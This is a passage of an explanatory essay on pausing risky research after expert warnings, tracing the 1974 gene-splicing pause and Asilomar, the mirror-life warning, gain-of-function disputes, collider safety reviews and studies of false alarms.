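# Pausing Dangerous Research When Experts Raise the Alarm

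## The parts of a warning trigger, shown on the 1974 gene-splicing pause

A warning trigger is a rule or practice by which a warning from experts leads to a slowdown or stop of some kind of research. Its advocates intend it for fields where a single accident or misuse could harm people far beyond the laboratory. A chemist who mishandles a solvent may injure the people in the room, but a microbiologist who lets a new infectious organism escape may start an outbreak. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, the historian of genetics Cobb (2025) quotes the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner as saying that, unlike car accidents, accidents in this field "are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

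The model that people usually cite dates from 1974, when a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. Seven months later, an international meeting let most of the work resume under safety rules. Scientists have since raised alarms over engineered pathogens, mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses) and the most capable AI systems.

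### Who decides in ordinary times

A research project normally passes several gatekeepers. A funding agency such as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks other scientists to judge proposals and pays for the ones they rate highly. An institutional biosafety committee, where a university has one, checks that an experiment has suitable precautions. A journal's editors and referees judge the finished paper.

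Funders, committees and journals each review a single proposal, laboratory or manuscript, and none of them is responsible for asking whether a whole field should wait. A journal sees the work only after the experiment is over. If a committee refuses a project, a rival in another city can still carry it out. A funder has influence only over the people it pays.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), written by a former NIH director, recounts an episode that shows how weak local controls could be. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, hesitated to share some hybrid viruses that might be hazardous. James Watson, director of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, listed ways to force him to hand them over. The next year NIH set up a biohazards committee, which had authority only over NIH's own laboratories. The committee agreed that outsiders should sign a memorandum on precautions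 before receiving such viruses, but a number of them did not follow it.

### Five parts and three distinctions

Anyone who designs a warning trigger has to settle five things:

- the *signal*, meaning the warning itself: who gives it, in what form and on what evidence;
- the *threshold*, or how strong or how widely shared the signal must be before anything stops;
- the *scope*, the set of experiments or projects that the pause covers;
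- the *means of holding*, whatever keeps people to the pause when they would rather get on with their work;
- the *release condition*, which is what must happen before the paused work may resume.

Scientists can improvise a pause after a warning, as they did in 1974, or agree beforehand which warning will stop which work. An improvised pause can fit the danger that turned up, but the scientists must settle all five parts in a hurry while their own experiments are on hold. Agreeing on a rule in advance gives them more time, but they have to guess what the danger will be.

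A stop means that nobody does the experiment until something changes, while a slowdown lets the work continue with more checks or in smaller steps.

Finally, scientists may impose a pause on themselves, or a government may impose it on them. In Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, the law professor Hank Greely distinguishes the 1974 pause on this basis from the US government's 2014 halt to funding for some virus research, which Greely describes as top-down.

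### The signal

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Inside a bacterium, the joined molecule can multiply along with its host. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry new genes into mammalian cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, planned to put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, so that the bacteria would copy them.

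Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor in June 1971, and the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in culture look like tumour cells. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Bacteria carrying the virus's genes might therefore settle in people and spread a cause of cancer. There was no evidence that this would happen, but no one could rule it out.

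Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted other scientists and then shelved the experiment. He later wrote that the laboratory deferred the work "until we could be sure that the risk was nonexistent", a condition that hardly any experiment could meet. Mertz later found a much easier way to join DNA and used it in June 1972 to make the SV40 hybrid. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, by the historian Yi (2025), recounts that she then destroyed the molecules in a steriliser and never put them into bacteria. Yi adds that this restraint left an opening for others. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco used the easier method with non-viral DNA, and they became the legal inventors of gene cloning instead of Mertz.

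Their success spread the worry from one laboratory to the field. In June 1973 Boyer told a conference on nucleic acids that the two had joined plasmids (small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another) carrying resistance to two different antibiotics, and had grown the result in *E. coli*. Two younger researchers asked for a discussion of the hazards, and on the last morning the remaining participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them. The Academy turned to Berg. By then, according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history in the magazine Distillations, strangers were telephoning Berg for materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment", often without having thought about the risk at all.

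Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the warning, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974. They acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" from few experimental data, and that they expected to postpone or even lose some worthwhile science.

### Threshold and scope

Nobody had set a required number of people beforehand, and a few were enough. The conference vote in 1973 took about half an hour. Berg picked six colleagues for a one-day meeting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974, which produced the appeal. By July it had eleven signatures and the endorsement of a division of the Academy's research council. Fredrickson thinks the endorsement mattered because it countered the impression that "a gang of seven (or perhaps, in the end, eleven)" Americans had acted on impulse. No one polled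 the field, and many scientists disagreed. The signatories were few, but they had standing. They included Boyer and Cohen, and several wanted to do the experiments they were asking others to give up.

Berg and the co-signatories asked for a voluntary stop to only two types of experiment, a narrower scope than the word "moratorium", which most later writers use, suggests. Type 1 was making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes those bacteria lacked, or that combined resistances to clinically useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature. Type 2 was linking DNA from animal viruses, cancer-causing or not, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or to other viral DNA. For experiments joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, they asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully. They decided which experiments to stop and which to slow by guessing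 which molecules were most dangerous.

The wording of such a line matters. When *Nature* reprinted the appeal, it dropped a word, and Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory, thought the text banned research he had done for years. He wrote to complain, and wished the Americans had been less pompous.

### How the pause held

The pause relied on little more than an appeal, with no inspections or penalties. Some leaders set an example. David Baltimore put aside a planned study of polio. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped the type 1 experiments he had under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing that parts of the restrictions should be tighter.

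By its organisers' account, the pause worked completely. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) calls it "universally observed", and so does the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This is hard to check because a quiet breach would have left little trace. The violation that historians record came later, in early 1977, when a San Francisco researcher racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified under its new safety rules. Yi reports that the group kept working with the clones for a time after discovering the mistake, and later destroyed them. If people broke written rules when they were close to a commercially valuable result, good faith alone might not have been enough to sustain a longer pause.

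Several circumstances made the 1974 pause easy to keep. Few people could do the experiments. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said in Connecticut Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), "You could, in a way, keep things 'under control'." Imperiale doubts that anyone could do so again now that the tools are cheap and widespread. Most American laboratories in the field depended on NIH money, so their members had reason to stay on good terms with the agency. The signatories had also promised a meeting early in 1975, so researchers who complied expected to lose only months.

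### Asilomar and the end of the pause

The letter gave two different conditions for ending the pause. Near the top, the signatories asked for deferral until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. At the end, they asked only that people wait until there had been attempts at evaluation and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Neither version specified a test, a level of risk or a person who would decide. In practice, the decision was made at the promised meeting.

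About 150 people gathered at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and about 60 came from outside the United States. Baltimore told them at the opening that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. They had very little new evidence. On the second day Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer of NIH immediately asked what had changed in six months.

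The best answer came from Brenner, who promoted biological containment. This means using bacteria and carrier DNA that researchers have crippled so that they cannot survive or multiply outside the laboratory, whereas physical containment relies on barriers such as walls, filters and gloves. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and designed a safer carrier by morning. Biological containment addressed the second half of the letter's main condition, a way to prevent spread, although the crippled strains were still mostly a plan.

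On the third evening, the lawyers added to the pressure by explaining who might be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill and suggesting that the labour department might end up writing the rules. According to Fredrickson, the scientists then united, determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. On the last morning, Brenner proposed a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. When Berg put the whole provisional statement to a vote just before lunch, four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

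The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) replaced the pause with the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk. Containment was to start strict and change as knowledge grew.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
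| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses; unsorted DNA from mammals and birds | Gloves, negative air pressure, hosts and carriers that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work whose product could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on exit, treated air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and carriers |

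The organisers asked researchers to keep deferring the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, the cloning of toxin genes, and any culture above ten litres that could make a harmful product. Most of the animal-virus work could resume, but more slowly.

The change also moved authority to NIH. An NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories the day after the meeting ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in mid-1976. Researchers could lose a grant for ignoring the guidelines, whereas ignoring the 1974 letter had risked the disapproval of colleagues. The guidelines also set numerical limits for biological containment. At the middle of three levels, no more than one bacterium in 100 million, on average, should survive outside the laboratory.

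### How the fears turned out

The meeting did not calm the public. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for its own three-month moratorium, and by 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. Berg spent those years testifying and travelling, and in 1977 he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". When asked on television that March whether he regretted the warning, he said it had been right for its time and place, but he did not know what he would do if he faced the choice again. Watson called the pause a silly emotional response.

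Meanwhile, the hazards did not appear. In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of the 1974 letter that cited more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, but he never needed to publish it. NIH began to relax its rules at the end of that year, and by January 1980 it had put nearly all the experiments at the lowest level of concern. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports hundreds of millions of experiments and no documented hazard to public health. Biologists had also found that species exchange DNA in nature, which weakened the idea that splicing it carried wholly unknown risks.

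On that record, the 1974 warning was a false alarm, because the work it concerned would have done no great harm. The clean record of the first years proves little by itself, since those experiments ran under containment. The later record is better evidence because by 1995, as Berg and Singer point out, most recombinant DNA work was unregulated and good high schools taught it. Some of the reassuring evidence was available in 1975, when Anderson and a colleague presented data at Asilomar showing that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. But the debate moved too fast for anyone to digest the data, and experts did not dismiss the fear of a runaway gut bacterium until 1977.

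Fredrickson objects to judging the decision by what came afterwards, since the people who made it could not have known. That is fair to them, but anyone who wants to know how often such alarms prove right has to count this one as wrong.

Berg judged the pause more favorably as he grew older. He came to believe that the scientists had won the public's trust because they raised the danger themselves, against their own interest, and that this had headed off restrictive laws. Baltimore likewise believes that things would have gone "a lot worse" without the pause. Neither claim is testable, and the uproar of 1976 and 1977 casts doubt on Berg's. Berg did not think the method would transfer well to other issues, however. In his view, it had worked because the issue was sudden and technical, and because the participants settled it before lasting opposition had formed. Disputes over embryos or modified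 crops, with money and religious conviction on several sides, met none of these conditions.

### What the meeting left out

Historians have criticised Asilomar more harshly than its participants have. Their main complaint, as Yi summarises it, is that a small circle of experts defined the problem as laboratory safety and so excluded everyone else. Baltimore announced at the opening that the meeting would not cover the genetic engineering of humans or military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who controls research, but did not. The activist group Science for the People sent an open letter asking that the pause continue until the public had a say, but participants never formally discussed it at the meeting. Alexander Capron, one of the invited lawyers, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks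 of experiments against the benefits, because that was "a social decision".

Two of the omissions look worse in hindsight. Cobb reports that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme and that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford filed for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg knew about the filing before the meeting and feared that publicity would derail the safety talks. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the whole attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

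Berg and Singer reply that the agenda was deliberately narrow because the meeting lasted only three and a half days, experiments were on hold, and human gene therapy and modified crops were too remote to assess. As for secrecy, Berg notes that journalists made up more than a tenth of those present and were free to criticise what they had seen, though they had agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

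The defence is good for gene therapy, which was speculation in 1975. It is weaker for weapons and money, because the weapons programme and the patent application already existed. Many people believed that the new Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with the weapons problem. That helps explain the silence but doesn't show it was wise. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in the campaign newsletter Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, goes further, arguing that the organisers had to exclude these questions because the meeting's purpose was to support a decision for voluntary controls under NIH.

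There is some evidence that a wider agenda makes agreement harder. For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, organisers brought roughly 300 people from six continents to Asilomar, including social scientists, activists and members of Indigenous communities, and put weapons, AI and public control on the programme. Cobb, who took part, describes the arguments as lively and useful, but the participants could not agree on a position for each theme. They instead published 27 separate "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of attendees.

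## Who raises the alarm and how reliable alarms have been

The 1974 letter was a false alarm, but one case is weak evidence about whether the next warning will also be false. Before anyone stops research because experts are worried, it helps to know how much weight different kinds of warning deserve and how often they have come true.

### Letters, reports, panels, surveys and resignations

An open letter shows that certain people are worried enough to sign it. It seldom contains enough evidence for readers to judge the danger themselves, so its persuasiveness depends on who signed. But the organisers chose whom to ask, and readers can't see who declined. People who signed late may have read only the letter, so 300 signatures can reflect a few people's judgement and many others' trust in them.

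A technical report is more useful because its authors have to set out their reasoning, so a specialist who disagrees can point to the step that fails. But the authors also choose which objections to answer, and few outsiders will work through several hundred pages. Organisations that read the summary and repeat its conclusion add no evidence.

Official panels don't always correct for this, even though their members can call for evidence from all sides. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a review for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner describe how American experts handled swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain resembling the one that killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. Three widely held theories about flu cycles pointed to a coming epidemic. When a federal advisory committee met in March,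 one member suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. President Ford then assembled the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously for mass vaccination, though many felt he had already decided.

In 1976, experts voted unanimously for mass vaccination against swine flu, partly because they had all learned the same theories. Officials had not included stockpiling the vaccine among the options they prepared for the President. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December, officials had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

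A survey reaches people whom no organiser would have thought to ask, but it collects their opinions without their reasons, and the answers depend on the wording. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15 percent of those they had contacted. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5 percent. Other respondents gave a median estimate of 10 percent for that outcome arising specifically from a failure to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so some of these figures are probably not settled beliefs.

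Insiders who resign in protest give up pay and position, which is evidence that they are sincere. They may also have seen things that outsiders have not, as the researchers who left AI companies with public warnings in 2026 presumably had. But confidentiality agreements can prevent them from showing their evidence, and colleagues who saw the same material and stayed usually say nothing publicly. Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether someone resigned over a danger or over a quarrel with management.

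### How the mirror life warning came about

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

The worry about mirror organisms is older than the famous warning. In 1992, after a team had made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Hardly anyone followed this up. When *Wired* asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us, according to the essay *Biological risk from the mirror world*. In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects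 to the US National Science Foundation, and they settled on mirror bacteria. The foundation awarded $4 million that year for work towards mirror cells. One participant, John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, recalled that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was at the meeting, according to Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, in MIT Technology Review.

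The alarm about mirror life came from people whose job was to look for catastrophes. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on extreme biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT that included mirror life. Esvelt grew worried, and in February 2022 he took the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake in it. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, but none of them could reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group was treating the danger as a hypothesis and inviting experts to disprove it. Glass came to believe it, and told Ornes, "The more this went on, the more I started feeling ill." Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared in the 2019 grant, also came to believe it.

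The group published its warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in *Science* in December 2024, together with a 299-page technical report. Thirty-eight researchers from ten countries signed the article, including Church. Two were Nobel laureates and 16 belonged to national academies. Most had started out sceptical, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. Their change of mind deserves more weight than 38 signatures alone would, because several gave up an ambition of their own. Experts who heard the argument and remained unconvinced would not have signed, so the list doesn't show how many there were.

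### The argument

Chemists can already make long strands of mirror DNA and large working mirror proteins. Other laboratories are trying to assemble ordinary living cells from non-living parts. If those laboratories succeed, and chemists can make mirror versions of the same parts, someone could assemble a mirror cell the same way. On its own, the mirror cell would be as vigorous as the natural bacterium it copied.

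A mirror bacterium could not easily use much of what ordinary bacteria eat, because those nutrients are chiral. But many species, including *E. coli*, can also grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think there is enough of this food in nature and inside animals. Engineers could also give the mirror bacterium the means to digest ordinary glucose.

The most alarming possibility is that immune systems might fail to stop mirror bacteria. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy body kills them, recognising them largely by the shape of their molecules. Experiments show that the body has trouble cutting mirror proteins into the fragments that trigger its defences, and that these proteins do not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply unchecked in people, other animals and plants. Outdoors,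 the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. The scientists who raised the alarm could not rule out an invasion of many ecosystems, with lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

The authors considered using crippled bacteria, the remedy that had helped end the gene-splicing pause, but rejected it. A crippled strain might evolve past its safeguards, and anyone who had one could remove them fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops would protect only some places. They saw little benefit to justify these risks, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell. They concluded that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe, but they wanted no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules.

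In the article they called the technology "likely at least a decade away". The science journalist Tom Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, attributes the more familiar estimate of 10 to 30 years to the technical report. Two of the signatories repeated that estimate in Think Global Health. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) suggests that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten the wait.

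### Endorsements and doubts

The warning gathered support quickly. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 people signed a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers issued a brief on the risks. The US Congressional Research Service, however, reviewed the call for a moratorium without endorsing it, according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*, an account of a Stanford discussion.

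These endorsements are less independent of one another than they look. Relman, one of the 38 signatories, co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment commentary with Cuéllar. Another signatory, Matthew Nicotra, co-wrote RAND's *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which takes the warning as its starting point and advises governments on how to explain it. The signatories' own nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop on the subject. The best outside check so far is probably by Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues.

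The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records individual remarks from a workshop and no consensus. The people raising the alarm had requested the workshop, but doubters also spoke. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking and that views vary. Others asked whether mirror organisms would survive in the wild and how quickly immune systems would respond to them.

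Some sceptics mainly doubt that anyone will make mirror life soon. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that it "lies far beyond the reach of present-day science". In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) objected that the conversation had abruptly shifted to hard limits on basic research. For Gizmodo, Cara (2026) asked several experts *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* One was "terrified", while another did not take the threat seriously at all, "because no one's ever come close to making mirror life". The signatories also think the technology is a decade or more away. That is a reason to take one's time, but it has no bearing on what a mirror bacterium would do if somebody made one.

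Doubts about the harm matter more. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". In 2026 he told Ornes that the danger was "about position 382 on my list", but also that the risk is very difficult to assess because so much is unknown. A recent modelling paper, *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, supports his claim about competitive disadvantage. Its simulations of mirror organisms competing with established life for food found severe limits on their growth across a broad range of conditions. This is evidence against a global invasion. It is weaker evidence against a mirror strain killing the people it infected, and weaker still against the danger from a strain engineered to eat ordinary sugar.

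Critics are right that immune systems can recognise some mirror molecules, but this offers only limited reassurance. Carbohydrates called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms, and immune systems recognise both. The anthrax bacterium has a capsule of mirror amino acids, and a vaccine based on that material produced useful antibodies. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* therefore describes mammals as "not completely defenseless", but cautions that antibody responses that depend on cutting up proteins would probably fail. The body may also fail to notice the infection in the first place, because the sensors that do this bind to chiral molecules, and *Microbial Primer*, a short review of the subject, considers mirror versions unlikely to trigger them. The immunologist Timothy Hand started from the idea that antibodies can fit any shape, but joined the 38 after looking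 at how the body starts making them.

Researchers can test part of this without building anything dangerous. A mirror drug should work as well against an ordinary bacterium as the ordinary drug would against a mirror bacterium, because the two interactions are mirror images. In *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, researchers made mirror forms of four approved antibiotics and tested them on ordinary bacteria. The mirror drugs had little or no effect, which implies that the ordinary versions would fail against mirror infections. The same team got strong antibody responses to mirror protein fragments, but only after attaching them to a carrier protein and adding an ingredient that stimulates immunity. This result is mildly encouraging for vaccines but is little guide to how an unvaccinated body would fare.

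So far the immune argument has held up better than the ecological one, though neither has had a decisive test. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, told Ireland that the immune question "shouldn't be hard to check" with a laboratory and some money. That seems right, so calling the risk "impossible to assess" is too strong.

People on both sides have something to lose. Zhu's laboratory works on molecules that a broad pause might cover. BBC Science Focus reports that Sebastian Oehm, one of the signatories, co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins. The signatories recommended not restricting such work, for the good reason that a protein cannot reproduce. Not everyone accepts that a living mirror cell would be nearly useless. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium where Japanese scientists discussed new drugs and mirror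 silk, with estimates of their economic value.

### Experts on both sides in July 2014

The warnings about mirror life have come from an organised group, while doubters have mostly spoken as individuals. Ten years earlier, two groups of scientists issued opposing statements about gain-of-function research within weeks of each other. This research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The dispute was over work that makes pathogens more dangerous, for instance by helping a bird flu virus spread between mammals.

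Several American laboratories had safety lapses in the summer of 2014. Staff at one may have been exposed to live anthrax, someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom, and a dangerous bird flu strain contaminated a sample of a milder one. On 14 July, 18 scientists and policy scholars calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group said that incidents with regulated pathogens were occurring more than twice a week on average in the United States. They wanted researchers to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was an objective, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Hundreds of others later signed their statement. Later that month a rival group, Scientists for Science, said it was confident that such work could be done safely and was essential to understanding disease. Its members thought the benefits were too unpredictable to calculate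 reliably, and they preferred making laboratories safer to limiting the experiments.

Both groups knew about the same accidents but differed over how much to trust containment and how much useful knowledge to expect. The policy scholar Roger Pielke, writing about a later symposium on the same dispute, sees "no empirical basis" for reconciling the two outlooks and suspects that unstated interests often take the place of evidence. There was some sign of this in 2014. Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose laboratories had made bird flu strains that spread between ferrets, signed the Scientists for Science statement, while the Cambridge group included epidemiologists and ethicists who would lose little if the experiments stopped. But Fouchier and Kawaoka also knew the experiments better than almost anyone, so simply discounting interested experts would mean ignoring some of the best-informed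 people.

Some of the same people have also signed warnings in different fields. Relman and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, were among the 18 signatories in 2014 and the 38 in 2024. They may be good at spotting dangers, or they may be too ready to see them. Either way, the same person's signatures on both warnings count for less than two independent judgments of how risky biology has become.

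### The collider scares

Physicists dealt quickly with an alarm about a new collider. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine for smashing gold nuclei together. A letter writer in *Scientific American* asked whether it could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but he mentioned another speculative possibility, a "strangelet", which is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains particles called strange quarks and might convert ordinary matter on contact. Newspapers soon asked whether the machine would destroy the Earth.

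Brookhaven's director convened a committee, which concluded that catastrophe could be "firmly excluded" (quoted in Pielke). Its best argument was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon for billions of years, and some of those collisions are at least as violent as the collider's. If they produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would no longer exist. This argument did not depend on the theory of strangelets. The collider started up in 2000 and did no harm.

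The same fears returned before the Large Hadron Collider, a much larger machine, opened near Geneva in 2008, and this time the earlier reassurance had to be revised. A tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly through the Earth, but one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay inside it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. These stars have survived for a very long time, so black holes of this kind cannot be dangerous.

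These reviews had weaknesses. One of the four authors of the 1999 assessment, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that a safety argument may itself contain a mistake. If *A* stands for "the argument is sound", the real chance of disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(disaster | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

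An argument might put the risk at one in a billion but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk would be one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the argument's figure. The remedy is to have several arguments that do not share assumptions, as the physicists eventually did.

Still, the collider alarm is a good model of how to set a warning aside. Outsiders raised it, and specialists answered it in public with observations that anyone could check. Biologists have no comparable observations for mirror life, because as far as anyone knows it has never existed on Earth.

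### Counting false alarms

Single cases can support either side, so it would be useful to know how often precaution has been mistaken. Critics of regulation have long argued that governments often act on false alarms. To test this, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 of the critics' own examples from books, articles, websites and interviews with experts in industry, universities and campaign groups. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

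| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence remained uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The dispute was about trading one risk for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides saccharin, the cases that held up as false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation, and a blight that led the US government to have farmers plant extra maize in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

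The critics' list does look careless. But the sample consists of cases that somebody had called false alarms, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. Calculating that rate would require a list of all warnings, compiled without knowing how they turned out. The result also depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. If all 32 undecided cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36. A study of warnings, and not only of regulations, would also count at least some of the 11 cases on which no government acted. The scare about the MMR vaccine was completely false, and it led many parents to refuse the vaccine.

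The category of real risks is also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the study for labelling uncertain risks as real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measured values. Cox argued that anyone using such criteria would find few false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner concede that some of the sorting is subjective, and they published the full list so that others could redo it.

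They also describe missed alarms as far more common than false ones. The comparison is shaky because the agency's editors had picked the missed alarms as case studies for an earlier volume. The 88 cases also mostly concern products and pollutants that people were already using, and none of the four false alarms involved stopping a line of research. Scientists can go on studying a banned sweetener and find out whether the ban was a mistake, but if researchers never make a mirror bacterium, nobody will ever be able to say with complete confidence that the warning about it was false.

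### When a warning has consequences

So far, experts have given most of these warnings without knowing what would follow. If a warning triggered a pause, they would know the consequence in advance. That should discourage idle warnings, but it also gives experts a reason to overstate or understate their concerns.

Some experts will keep quiet about their concerns. An immunologist who is uneasy about one experiment may say nothing if a pause would make a colleague's students lose their projects. The field's history is also discouraging, since by 1977 Paul Berg was calling the aftermath of the gene-splicing warning nightmarish. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that some scientists may have vested interests in lines of research that could lead towards mirror bacteria. Officials also have reasons to keep quiet. Hansen and Tickner cite an analysis by David Ozonoff and Leslie Boden, who noted that an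 agency admitting to a hazard must then do something about it, and that industry may attack it for causing hysteria. Some companies have recruited reputable scientists to deny risks before there were any findings.

Some people gain from a warning. A laboratory that is behind in a race benefits if everyone stops. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs, and in July he announced a new AI company, xAI. He had voiced worries about AI for years, so his concern may have been sincere, but an outsider could not tell this from his signature. The grants of researchers who study a danger also depend on other people believing in it.

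In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model of how much an official can learn from an adviser who wants a different response than the official would choose, when the official must rely on the adviser's word. Suppose the adviser knows the severity of a danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and wants a response stronger than the official would choose by a fixed amount *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the adviser can at best convey "mild" or "serious", and will call anything above 0.3 serious. An adviser who wants a weaker response by the same amount will call a danger serious only if it is above 0.7. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the official learns nothing, because the adviser would give the same message whatever the facts were. Real experts care about their reputations and can often show evidence, so communication rarely fails this badly. Still, the model explains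 why a bare statement of alarm or reassurance is much less useful than an argument that others can check.

### Whether false alarms weaken later ones

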